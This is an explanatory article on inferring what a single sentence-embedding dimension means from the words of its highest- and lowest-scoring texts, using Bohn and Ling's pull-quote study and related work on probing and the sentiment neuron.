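# Explaining one dimension of a sentence embedding by the words of its highest- and lowest-scoring texts

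## Sentence embeddings, their dimensions and the pull-quote task

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes for a sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use embeddings to find passages that answer a query even when the wording differs. Programmers also use them to group texts, classify them, and fetch background material for a chatbot. Each position in the list is called a dimension, or coordinate, and its value for a given text is its activation. A typical list has several hundred dimensions or more. The people who train an ordinary embedding model do not choose what each dimension represents, and the finished model does not include a description of what each one means.

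A simple way to guess at the meaning of a dimension is to collect the texts that score highest and lowest on it and see which words set them apart. Bohn and Ling (2020) did this in *Catching Attention with Automatic Pull Quote Selection*, while trying to predict which sentences of a news article an editor would lift out and print in large type. This gave them a handful of word lists. How much those lists explain depends on where the embedding's numbers come from and on what the prediction task was.

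### How Sentence-BERT computes an embedding

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) starts from BERT, a language network that other researchers had trained on a large body of text. BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes some information from the other tokens into every token's vector, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". The base version has twelve layers and ends with a vector of 768 numbers for each token. A sentence of ten tokens therefore gives ten vectors and a sentence of twenty gives twenty, which makes the two sentences awkward to compare.

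Sentence-BERT adds a pooling step, which turns the token vectors into a single vector of the same width. Reimers and Gurevych tried three versions. The first keeps only the vector of a special marker that opens every input, the second takes the largest value at each coordinate, and the third, called mean pooling, takes the average. They made mean pooling their default, and it is still the default in Sentence Transformers, the software library that distributes these models, according to the *Modules* section of its manual.

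Suppose a sentence has T tokens, and write h(t, j) for the value at coordinate j in the final vector of token t. Coordinate j of the sentence embedding is then

e(j) = [h(1, j) + h(2, j) + … + h(T, j)] / T

The averaging runs separately for each coordinate. Here is an example with three tokens and invented values for three of the 768 dimensions:

| Token | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
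|---|---|---|---|
| justice | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| matters | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| here | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| **Sentence (average)** | **0.6** | **0.3** | **−0.2** |

The sentence has an activation of 0.6 on dimension 1, mostly because of "justice". Three tokens at 0.6 each would have given the same average, so the embedding alone doesn't show whether one token or several produced the score. A long sentence needs many tokens with positive values, or a few with extremely high ones, to score high. In a sentence of thirty tokens, one token at 1.2 and twenty-nine at zero give an activation of only 0.04. An activation also can't be treated as a sum of fixed word scores, because the vector for "justice" depends on the words around it.

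(The example leaves out two tokens. BERT's input has a marker at each end, and the pooling code that BGE, another family of embedding models, gives in its documentation includes both in the average. A three-word sentence is in practice an average of at least five vectors.)

Mean pooling alone does not make a good embedding. Reimers and Gurevych measured the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the similarity of two embeddings and human ratings of how alike the two sentences were. Averaged vectors from unmodified BERT scored 54.81 across seven test sets, below the 61.32 of an older method that averages one fixed vector per word. After further training on sentence pairs, the same base-size network with the same pooling scored 74.89.

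Bohn and Ling used a model of this kind, bert-base-nli-mean-tokens. It is a base-size BERT trained further on natural language inference (NLI) data, which consists of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other. It averages over the tokens to produce an embedding of 768 numbers. The model dates from 2019 and is now outdated. The Sentence Transformers page for *bert-base-nli-cls-token*, a related model that uses the opening marker instead of the mean, has a warning that the model is deprecated because its embeddings are of low quality.

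*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) divides the multilingual models in use in 2026 into encoders in BERT's line and large language models adapted to output embeddings. The adapted models include leading ones with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's small model of October 2026, which was adapted from a language model and takes images, audio and video as well as text. It still averages over tokens before a final linear step that produces 768 numbers.

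### Why a dimension comes with no stated meaning

Reimers and Gurevych call their embeddings "semantically meaningful", by which they mean, according to a footnote, only that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which multiplies two embeddings coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. Only the total matters, so two sentences can get the same score whether they agree on the first hundred dimensions or the last hundred. Swapping dimensions 12 and 500 in every embedding would not change any similarity.

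So the standard for a good embedding applies to the whole list of numbers. It doesn't specify what a single dimension tracks, if anything. A dimension might still track something a person could name, but that would need evidence, since the model's makers never claimed it.

Some embeddings have labelled parts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose features are answers to fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is about sports. These models do not yet seem to perform as well as ordinary embeddings. Opitz and colleagues suggest this is probably because a set of questions that works for all texts is hard to find. The paper also describes S3BERT, which has blocks of coordinates trained so that similarity within each block follows one aspect of meaning, such as negation. S3BERT's labels apply to whole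 blocks, so the individual coordinates remain unlabelled. For most models in everyday use, people have to work out what a dimension does from the texts after training.

### Pull quotes as a prediction task

A pull quote is a passage from an article that an editor repeats on the page in large type to catch the reader's eye. It also breaks up the columns and gives browsing readers a place to start. Bohn and Ling turned the choice of pull quotes into a classification task, in which a model estimates the probability that an editor used a given sentence from an article as a pull quote.

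Bohn and Ling collected 14,628 articles, each with at least one pull quote, from four outlets: 11,112 from Canada's *National Post*, 1,267 from *Cosmopolitan*, 1,183 from *The Intercept* and 1,066 from the *Ottawa Citizen*. Editors often trim a pull quote or replace a "she" with a name, so they traced each quote to the sentence or sentences it came from. Those source sentences are the positive examples, even where the quote used only part of a sentence. All other sentences in the same articles are negative examples.

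| Part of the data | Articles | Positive sentences | Negative sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,239 | 18,640 | 477,609 |
| Validation | 1,462 | 2,625 | 67,258 |
| Test | 2,927 | 5,326 | 135,353 |
| **All** | **14,628** | **26,591** | **680,220** |

Bohn and Ling split the data by article, so no article has sentences in both the training and test sets. The average article has about 48 sentences, and fewer than two of them are positive.

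Three quarters of the articles come from a single Canadian newspaper, so the words that distinguish positive sentences may partly reflect what that paper covers and how its editors work. A negative label means only that an editor did not choose the sentence, and many of the 680,220 negatives might have served just as well. Nine volunteers rated candidate sentences from 50 of the test articles on a scale from 1 to 5, according to how much each sentence made them want to read on. The true pull-quote sentences averaged 2.75, while those selected by one simple model averaged 2.86. The gap is small, but it is a reason to treat the labels as a record of what editors chose.

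### Logistic regression, n-grams and AUC

Logistic regression turns one or more input numbers into a probability. With a single input x it has the form

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w·x)))

where training sets the weight w and the constant b. Take b = −0.5 and w = 2, again invented. A sentence with an activation of 0.6 gets p = 0.67, and a sentence at −0.2 gets p = 0.29. If w is positive, p rises with x, and if w is negative, p falls as x rises. With only one input, then, the classifier puts sentences in the order of their activations or in exactly the reverse order. It has no other option.

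Under 4 per cent of the sentences are positive, so a classifier could be right 96 per cent of the time by labelling every sentence negative. Bohn and Ling therefore trained with balanced class weights, which count an error on one positive sentence as much as the same error on about 26 negative ones. With these weights, p can still be used to rank the sentences, but it no longer gives the actual probability that a sentence is a pull quote. That probability is far below 50 per cent for a sentence with p = 0.5.

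AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a ranking. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with 50 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent for a perfect order. Say an article has five sentences, and a classifier scores them like this:

| Sentence | Pull quote? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.8 |
| B | no | 0.7 |
| C | yes | 0.4 |
| D | no | 0.3 |
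| E | no | 0.1 |

Two positives and three negatives make six positive-negative pairs. Sentence A scores higher than all three negatives. Sentence C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. The classifier orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is 83 per cent.

Bohn and Ling compute this figure for each article separately and then average over the articles, because some articles are more quotable throughout than others. If a second article is added to the example, with one positive sentence at 0.95 and four negatives at 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.82, its AUC is 100 per cent and the average of the two articles is 92. If all ten sentences are pooled, only 12 of the 21 pairs are ranked correctly, which is 57 per cent. The classifier still chooses just as well within each article, but the pooled figure also compares positives from the first article with negatives from the second, which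 an editor never has to do.

The choice also matters for single dimensions. Suppose a dimension is high in every sentence of a political article and low in every sentence of a recipe, but does not vary within either. It scores 50 per cent on the averaged measure, even though it separates politics from cooking. Each article also counts equally whatever its length, which again gives the *National Post* most of the weight.

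An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The phrase "fight for justice" contains three 1-grams (its words), two 2-grams ("fight for" and "for justice") and one 3-gram. Bohn and Ling used n-grams alone as inputs to logistic regression, representing each sentence by how often each of 1,000 n-grams occurred in it. Single words gave an average AUC of 73.9 per cent, 2-grams 72.3 and 3-grams 65.6. They also tried sequences of characters, and pairs of characters gave the highest average AUC, 75.4 per cent.

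Models like these are easy to inspect because each weight applies to a string that a person can read. The ten character pairs with the highest weights all consist of a quotation mark followed by a letter, so a reader can see without any special method that the model has learned to detect the start of direct speech. Weights on the 768 dimensions of an embedding are harder to interpret, because each dimension is identified only by its position in a list.

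## The procedure and its published result

Bohn and Ling wanted to find out what the embedding was picking up in pull quotes. An appendix to their paper gives their procedure in four steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression with that dimension as its only input (a one-feature classifier). Note whether the weight w is positive or negative.
2. From all the test sentences, take the k with the highest activation, the middle 2k, and the k with the lowest. They used k = 2,000.
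3. Join the sentences of each group into one long document, and run TF-IDF on the three documents.
4. If w is positive, read the top-ranked terms of the high group. If w is negative, read those of the low group.

TF-IDF is a score for a term in a document. It rises with how often the term occurs there and falls with the number of documents that contain it. The top-ranked terms make up the term list. A person then reads the list and sums it up in a short phrase, called the theme label.

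### What each step contributes

The classifier in step 1 has two fitted numbers, w and b, but only the sign of w affects the term list. With balanced class weights, w is positive exactly when the pull-quote sentences have a higher average activation than the other sentences, so finding its sign doesn't require fitting a model.

To see why, start from w = 0 and b = 0, where every sentence gets p = 0.5. Write m₁ for the average activation of the positive sentences and m₀ for that of the negative ones. The two classes carry equal total weight, so a small increase in w improves the fit at a rate proportional to

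m₁ − m₀

If the positives average 0.12 and the negatives 0.05, the fit improves as w rises above zero. Logistic regression has no local optimum other than the best fit, so the best w must be positive. Bohn and Ling used the Python library scikit-learn and kept its default penalty on large weights, which pulls w towards zero but can't make it negative.

Steps 2 and 3 do not use the pull-quote labels. The groups come from all 140,679 test sentences, of which only 3.8 per cent are pull-quote sentences. A random 2,000 would include about 76 of them. Even if the high group for a good dimension had three times that share, almost 1,800 of its 2,000 sentences would not be pull-quote sentences.

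A term list describes one end of a dimension in this collection of news sentences, and most of the text used to produce it is unrelated to pull quotes. Someone who used the same sentences to study clickbait would get the same three groups and three rankings for dimension 483. The clickbait labels could change only which dimensions looked worth studying and which end to read.

In step 3 the terms are n-grams of one to three words. Before forming them, the program removes very common words, such as "the" and "for", that appear on a stop list. "Fight for justice" therefore yields "fight", "justice" and the two-word term "fight justice", which isn't in the original sentence. Bohn and Ling also used sublinear term frequency, which replaces a count c with 1 + ln(c). A term that occurs 100 times then counts as 5.6, so a very frequent word can't dominate a list through its count alone.

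The table below gives each choice with what the paper leaves open.

| Choice | Value | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | bert-base-nli-mean-tokens, 768 dimensions | |
| Classifier | Logistic regression in scikit-learn, L2 penalty with C = 1.0, balanced class weights | Version of the library |
| Dimensions shown | The five with the best AUC | Whether validation or test AUC decided the choice (the published figures are for the test set) |
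| Sentences to group | All test sentences, positive and negative | |
| Group sizes | 2,000 high, 4,000 middle, 2,000 low | Why k = 2,000, and whether other sizes give similar lists |
| Middle group | "the middle 2k" | Whether "middle" goes by rank or by value |
| Documents | One per group, three in all | Order of the sentences within each document |
| Terms | One to three words, English stop list | |
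| Term frequency | Sublinear | |
| Other TF-IDF settings | The library's defaults | |
| Length of the term list | Twenty terms per dimension | Why twenty, and the score of each term |
| Sign of w | Positive or negative for each dimension | The sign for each of the five dimensions |

Most of these gaps are small. The order of the sentences, for instance, affects only the few n-grams that span two sentences. The missing signs matter more to anyone who wants to reuse a label. Without the sign for dimension 294, a reader can't tell whether the words in its list go with high or low activations, so they can't apply the label to a new sentence.

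The definition of "middle" is also ambiguous. The natural reading is by rank, with the middle group being the 4,000 test sentences around the median when sorted by activation, roughly positions 68,340 to 72,339. It could also be defined by value, for example as the 4,000 sentences closest to the average activation. If the activations are skewed, the two definitions would give different sentences. No one reads the middle group's terms, but the group is one of the three documents in the TF-IDF calculation, so its contents can change the scores of the other two. Bohn and Ling released code with the paper, and an exact replication would have to take the definition from that code.

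### Grouping by probability and grouping by activation

In the main text, Bohn and Ling write that in step 2 they grouped the test sentences into high, medium and low by predicted pull-quote probability, but in the appendix they group them by the feature's value, or activation. The two groupings are the same, except that they may differ in which end counts as high, because a one-feature classifier can only keep the order of the activations or reverse it.

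Here are four sentences with invented activations. The third column uses the classifier from the earlier example, with b = −0.5 and w = 2, and the last column changes w to −2.

| Sentence | Activation | p when w = 2 | p when w = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

With the positive weight, sentence A has both the highest activation and the highest probability. With the negative weight, A has the lowest probability and D the highest. If each group held one sentence, the high-probability group would change from A to D. Step 4 handles this change by selecting the list from whichever end of the dimension has the highest p.

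Both descriptions give the same middle group if "middle" means the middle of the ranking, since reversing a ranking leaves its middle in place. If "medium probability" instead meant p close to 0.5, the group would be the texts near the classifier's decision boundary. In the example, that boundary is at an activation of 0.25 with the positive weight and −0.25 with the negative one, while the median activation is 0.05.

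### Five dimensions and their term lists

Bohn and Ling fitted a one-feature classifier for each of the 768 dimensions and published the results for the best five. The whole embedding gives an average AUC of 76.7 per cent in their simplest network, and the best single dimension gives 65.4. The terms below are about half of each list, in the published order.

| Dimension | AUC (%) | Some of its twenty terms | Theme label |
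|---|---|---|---|
| 483 | 65.4 | important, want, political, people, economy, risk, free, politics, willingness, problem | Politics and doing the right thing |
| 476 | 64.8 | good, dangerous, careful, exhausting, easy, win, difficult, right direction, deserve, right thing | Working hard on difficult or dangerous things |
| 262 | 64.1 | people, slavery, unions, women, workers, angry, praise, men, embarrassed, respect | Discrimination |
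| 312 | 63.8 | scared, easy, dangerous, sad, difficult, scary, exciting, amazing, fear, fun | Strong emotions, both positive and negative |
| 294 | 63.5 | important, people, feel, cares, difference, young people, really important, social justice, right, understand | Social justice |

Some entries look odd because the library splits words at apostrophes and drops single letters. The full list for dimension 476 includes "isn", "doesn" and "don", from "isn't", "doesn't" and "don't". The list for dimension 483 has "don want" for the same reason, and its "think important" could come from "I think it's important". Seven of the hundred published entries are two-word terms and none has three words, so the longer n-grams add little here.

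The lists are also less distinct than their labels. The hundred entries contain 76 different terms, and 18 of those appear on more than one list. "Want", "really", "people", "better", "said" and "good" each appear on three lists. Dimensions 476 and 312 share "good", "easy", "dangerous" and "difficult", although one label is about hard work and the other about emotion.

The words that most clearly suggest a label are often not at the top of the list. "Social justice" is fourteenth on the list for dimension 294, behind general words such as "important", "want", "things" and "need". "Discrimination" isn't on the list for dimension 262, so Bohn and Ling presumably inferred it from "slavery", "women" and "workers". The label for dimension 483 mentions doing the right thing, but "right thing" is on the list for dimension 476.

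For each dimension they also print the test sentence that its classifier scores highest. In no particular order, the five are:

- "You are the boss of what you put out there."
- "It's about equal rights."
- "There is a moral duty to provide that which only riches make possible."
- "It sounds [easy enough] but it was really difficult."
- "That type of unstructured schedule isn't for everyone, but I love it."

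These examples make the lists more concrete, but each is a single sentence out of 140,679. Some could fit more than one label. The sentence about equal rights could go under discrimination or social justice, and the one about a difficult task under hard work or, less obviously, strong emotions. All five are short, with thirteen words at most, which is likely when the activation is an average over tokens.

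### From word lists to advice for writers

The larger aim was to learn what makes people want to read on. Bohn and Ling concluded that each of the five dimensions is sensitive to a theme, or a mix of themes, "generally interesting and important to society". They then turned the themes into advice, using a diagram near the start of their paper to recommend messages related to two or more of nine items: morality, difficulty, politics, danger, the economy, discrimination, strong emotions, problems and justice. Each item corresponds to something in the theme labels or the term lists.

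Five lists of words are weak evidence for that advice. Bohn and Ling call the labels their own interpretations, and they did not test them. They did not ask other people to label the same lists or check whether sentences about discrimination get extreme activations on dimension 262. The advice is to combine two themes in a sentence, but they report no experiment on such sentences. Their nine volunteers rated real pull quotes and the choices of five automatic methods, none of which scored sentences by a single dimension.

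The same diagram lists strong emotions as a recommended subject, most likely because of the label for dimension 312. This conflicts somewhat with its advice not to worry about being "exciting" or about positive and negative sentiment, which was included because direct measures of sentiment and emotional intensity had predicted pull quotes poorly. The published analysis doesn't show whether dimension 312 picks up emotion in a way that the direct measures miss, or tracks something that often comes with emotional words, such as people talking informally about their own experience. The second explanation would also fit the words "felt", "really", "kind" and "pretty" on the dimension's list.

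Bohn and Ling published results only for the end of each dimension that goes with a higher pull-quote probability. They mention in a footnote that the other end could be studied in the same way, to learn what bores people. Listing the terms for that end would take almost no extra work, since step 3 already ranks the terms of all three groups, and it would help with interpretation. If the opposite end of dimension 294 were full of sports scores, "social justice" would look like a narrow description of a broader contrast between opinion and reporting.

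### Related methods since 2020

Later researchers have applied similar steps to groups of texts formed in other ways. *Answer is All You Need* (2024) describes InBedder, an embedding model trained to follow instructions, which can also generate short answers about a text. The method for explaining its clusters resembles step 3. It sorts the texts into K clusters of similar embeddings, joins the model's outputs for each cluster into one document, and ranks the words of the K documents by TF-IDF. Each document's top words become the keywords for its cluster. Because clustering uses the whole embedding, the keywords describe a region of the space rather than any one coordinate. They also come from text that the model generated, whereas Bohn and Ling used the original sentences.

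Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra (2025), in *TOPol*, kept the idea of two opposite ends but looked for directions, which are weighted combinations of dimensions. They used 9,986 Amazon reviews and the internal activations of Google's language model Gemma 3 4B. Within each of 14 topics, their program split the reviews into two groups and took the direction from one group's average to the other's. It then removed that direction from the data and looked for another. To describe a direction, they ranked terms by the difference in average TF-IDF between its two ends, so the description depended on the words at both ends.

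Gomez and colleagues also added two checks that the pull-quote study lacks. A clustering program will always find some way to split a set of texts in two, so they kept a direction only if it could be reproduced across halves of the data, and 543 directions passed this test. They also tried the method where they knew part of the answer. The reviews' star ratings gave them a known direction for positive and negative opinion, and the program found a close match in every topic without access to the ratings. After these checks, they interpreted the directions that had little to do with opinion. One of these, within a topic on electronics, separated reviews of computer accessories from reviews of audio equipment. Both the distinctive words and the reviews nearest each end supported that reading.

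Another approach starts with a named property and looks for the dimensions that respond to it. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) does this for embeddings from BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, using sentence pairs that each isolate one of nine linguistic properties. It estimates how relevant each dimension is to a property with a score that combines statistical tests, mutual information (a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another) and feature selection. Because the property is named in advance, no one has to guess a label from a list of words. However, the method can only find properties that someone has built sentence pairs for, whereas a term list can suggest a theme that nobody had in mind.

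## What makes a dimension informative

Bohn and Ling call a dimension informative if its activation alone tends to rank pull-quote sentences above the other sentences in the same article. They measure this with the AUC of the one-feature classifier, averaged over articles.

The classifier affects the AUC only through the sign of its weight, w. With one input, it either keeps the order of the activations or reverses it, because the slope of the logistic curve, w · p · (1 − p), has the same sign as w everywhere. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so w = 0.1 and w = 10 give the same result, and a negative w turns an AUC of A into 100 − A. For example, if a dimension's raw activations give an AUC of 34.6 per cent, a negative w changes it to 65.4. Anyone could reproduce the published figures by sorting each article's sentences by activation and taking one plus or minus sign per dimension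 from the training data.

This definition assumes that pull quotes lie towards one end of the dimension. If editors consistently preferred sentences with mid-range activations, the AUC could still be close to 50 per cent. The definition also assumes that pull quotes lie towards the same end in most articles. If a dimension was high in pull quotes from political columns and low in those from celebrity interviews, the two effects could cancel out and leave the average AUC near 50 per cent.

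The sign can also lower a dimension's score. It comes from all the training sentences pooled together, while the AUC compares sentences within an article. If the pooled sentences give the opposite sign from the comparison within articles, the dimension scores below 50. The five published dimensions all score above 63, so their signs fit the comparison within articles.

### Predicting alone, adding to the rest, and encoding a concept

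People also call a dimension informative when it improves a prediction that already uses the other dimensions, or when it encodes a concept, meaning that its activation tracks something like politics or negation. A dimension can do one of these things without the others. Here are four sentences from an invented article, with their activations on three invented dimensions:

| Sentence | Pull quote? | About politics? | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
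|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | no | yes | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Dimension 1 orders three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, for an AUC of 75 per cent. Dimension 3 is dimension 1 divided by two, so it has the same AUC on its own but adds no information to a classifier that already has dimension 1.

Dimension 2 alone has an AUC of 50, counting each tie as half. But subtracting twice dimension 2 from dimension 1 gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which separates the pull quotes perfectly. Ranking by single-dimension AUC would put dimension 2 last, even though it is the best dimension to add to dimension 1.

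Dimension 2 also encodes politics exactly, but politics has no connection with pull quotes in this article, because one of the two political sentences is a pull quote and so is one of the other two. Dimension 1 predicts pull quotes only because A scores slightly above B and C slightly above D. Both political sentences are at its high end too, so a term list for that end would be full of political words, and a reader might wrongly conclude that editors like politics.

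Bohn and Ling did not test whether any of their five dimensions adds something to the other 767. Their figures do suggest that the five overlap. Suppose that activations follow bell curves of equal width for pull quotes and other sentences, and that the five dimensions vary independently within each class. An AUC of A then corresponds to a gap between the class averages of

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(A)

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹(A) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share A of the curve below it. The five gaps are 0.56, 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. For independent dimensions the squares add up, so the combined gap is 1.16, which corresponds to an AUC of about 79 per cent. The linear model with all 768 dimensions reaches only 76.7. Real activations won't follow these curves exactly, but the likely explanation is that the five dimensions partly repeat one another, as their term lists do.

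Experiments on other embedding models support the same conclusion. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, removed one dimension at a time and remeasured performance. E5-large's average score on 12 classification datasets stayed within about 0.001 of the original whichever of its 1,024 dimensions they removed, and for 430 of them the score rose. Removing a random half of the dimensions reduced the performance of their six models in classification and retrieval by less than 10 per cent.

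Takeshita and colleagues found no strong relation between how correlated a model's dimensions were and how well its performance held up after the cuts, so duplication among dimensions probably doesn't explain the result. They suggest that a random cut removes harmful dimensions along with useful ones. Under either explanation, a good score alone is weak evidence that removing the dimension would hurt the model's performance.

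### How the best dimension compares with simpler predictors

An AUC of 65.4 per cent means that dimension 483 puts roughly one pair in three in the wrong order. The table compares it with other predictors from the same study.

| Predictor | Classifier | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 dimensions | Linear network | 76.7 |
| Counts of 1,000 character pairs | Logistic regression | 75.4 |
| Counts of 1,000 single words | Logistic regression | 73.9 |
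| Number of quotation marks | AdaBoost | 68.3 |
| **Dimension 483 (best)** | Logistic regression | **65.4** |
| Clickbait detector | Logistic regression | 63.8 |
| **Dimension 294 (fifth best)** | Logistic regression | **63.5** |
| Density of personal pronouns | AdaBoost | 62.3 |
| Share of difficult words | AdaBoost | 61.3 |
| Concreteness of the words | AdaBoost | 61.1 |
| Position in the article | AdaBoost | 57.4 |
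| Positive sentiment | AdaBoost | 53.1 |

Counting quotation marks works better than any single dimension, so some dimensions may score well because they respond to quoted speech. Dimension 483 scores 15.4 points above chance, which is a lot for one of 768 dimensions, but the whole embedding scores 26.7 points above chance.

Bohn and Ling trained the clickbait detector on 32,000 headlines, half of them clickbait, and then applied it to article sentences without training it on any pull quotes. It scores 63.8, the same as dimension 312, the fourth-best dimension. A top-five dimension therefore finds pull quotes about as well as a model trained to detect clickbait.

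The rows are not quite comparable, because the 19 handcrafted features, such as pronoun density, had the more flexible classifier. AdaBoost combines many small decision trees, and a tree can favour a range in the middle of a feature. For example, pull quotes occur slightly more often about a quarter of the way through an article. A tree can give that stretch a high score, but logistic regression on position alone could only favour the beginning or the end. The embedding had a different advantage, since its best dimension was selected from 768.

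### Picking five dimensions out of 768

When many dimensions are tested, some will score well by luck. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) trained BERT further on eight language tasks, then tested it using only two dimensions of its final vector, trying many random pairs. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the best pair's accuracy fell from 70.4 per cent on the data used to choose it to 65.3 per cent on new data. On QQP, a much larger dataset of paired questions, it fell only from 89.1 to 89.0 per cent.

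(All 768 dimensions got 90.1 on QQP, so two were nearly enough. But the training had reshaped the whole network for that task, whereas the pull-quote study used its embedding model as it came.)

The pull-quote test set is large enough to keep luck small, and the size of the effect is easy to estimate. Take an article with m positive and n negative sentences, and a useless dimension that orders them at random. The variance of its AUC is

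(m + n + 1) / (12mn)

The average test article has about 2 positives and 46 negatives, which gives a variance of 49/1,104, or 0.044. The standard deviation is therefore 21 percentage points, so a single article provides almost no evidence. Averaging over 2,927 articles divides the standard deviation by √2,927, or about 54, which reduces it to 0.39 points.

Articles with only one positive sentence are noisier. If every article had just one, the chance error would be 0.55 points. The test set also includes articles with more than one, so a reasonable estimate is 0.4 to 0.5 points.

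The highest of 768 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 768 useless dimensions would therefore score about

50 + 3.2 × 0.45 ≈ 51.5 per cent

Dimensions that rise and fall together would count as fewer attempts, which would usually lower this figure. Dimension 483, at 65.4, is far above anything that selection could produce. A cruder check supports the same conclusion. An article's AUC lies between 0 and 100, so with an average of 65.4, the standard deviation across articles is at most 48 points. Even at that maximum, the standard error of the average would be only 0.9 points, and the dimension would be 17 standard errors above chance.

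The order of the top five is much less certain. If the errors of two dimensions are unrelated, the difference between their scores has an error of about 0.6 points. Neighbours in the published ranking differ by 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 points. With a new set of articles, neighbours could easily swap places, or a dimension that just missed the list could enter it. Dimension 483, ranked first, is probably better than dimension 294, ranked fifth, because the gap of 1.9 points between them is about three times the error.

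All of this analysis treats the articles as independent draws from the same four outlets, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold for a different newspaper.

### The sentiment unit

The best-known case of a single informative number comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text step by step, solely to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network kept a running state of 4,096 numbers, called units. They used its final state to represent the whole text, much like an embedding.

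When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews, one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of a set of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096 units. The unit's activations formed two separate humps, one for each kind of review. They concluded that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment the network had kept, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) announced the result to the public in similar terms.

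In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested that conclusion by deleting the unit and retraining the classifier. The table gives the accuracy they reported on the IMDB reviews and on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Units given to the classifier | SST (%) | IMDB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 91.46 |
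| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 91.77 |

The unit predicts sentiment well alone but adds almost nothing to the other units. On SST, the classifier did slightly better without it. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. So other units also held plenty of information about sentiment. The small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 showed only that they added little to this unit, which also happens when units carry the same information.

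Radford and colleagues also had evidence that the deletion test does not undermine. When they held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews, the reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. The network therefore used the unit when generating text, although some of the negative reviews still contained cheerful sentences. The only evidence for dimension 483 is one AUC and a list of words.

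Mean pooling may also make a single dimension of a Sentence-BERT embedding less informative. Donnelly and Roegiest found that more units received large weights when they averaged the network's state over the whole text than when they used the final state. They studied a different kind of network, so this is only suggestive. Later work on large language models, such as *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looks for a sentiment direction, which can involve more than one unit.

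### What goes wrong when researchers probe single neurons

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal numbers to test whether they predict some property, such as the tense of a verb. The one-feature classifier is a probe with a single input. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) examines the usual way of ranking neurons in a multilingual BERT, where a neuron is one of the 768 positions in a word's vector. The experiments covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

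Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by how well a probe does with the top-ranked ones. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. In about half of the combinations they tested, one probe using randomly ordered neurons, or even the worst neurons first, could beat another probe using its own best neurons. One of the probes did well partly by memorising which words went with which labels.

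Bohn and Ling largely avoid this problem because their classifier, with one input and a fixed order, cannot memorise anything. It is also close to a ranking method that Antverg and Belinkov propose, which scores each neuron by the difference between its average values for the two labels. That difference has the same sign as w.

The other pitfall, that a neuron may carry information the network never uses, does apply. To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the values of neurons and checked how the network's word predictions changed. Setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in the second layer to zero usually made no difference. Shifting a few neurons towards the values typical of another label had much more effect. For Spanish gender in that layer, shifting 50 neurons changed the gender but kept the word in 37 per cent of predictions, whereas setting 50 to zero never did. Their difference-of-averages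 ranking was usually the best at finding neurons that the network used, but mostly did worse than the other rankings at finding neurons that helped a probe.

A similar test is possible for a sentence embedding, even though it doesn't predict a next word. Someone could shift dimension 483 and check which sentences then have similar embeddings. The published AUC doesn't measure the effect of that shift.

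Even when a model can predict a property from embeddings, the embeddings may not encode that property. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict human descriptions of words from BERT's word vectors, then repeated the test with deliberately corrupted data. On one set of ratings, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real values. After shuffling, the correlation was still 0.30, compared with 0.01 for random noise. On another set, they replaced each concept's true category with a random one, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

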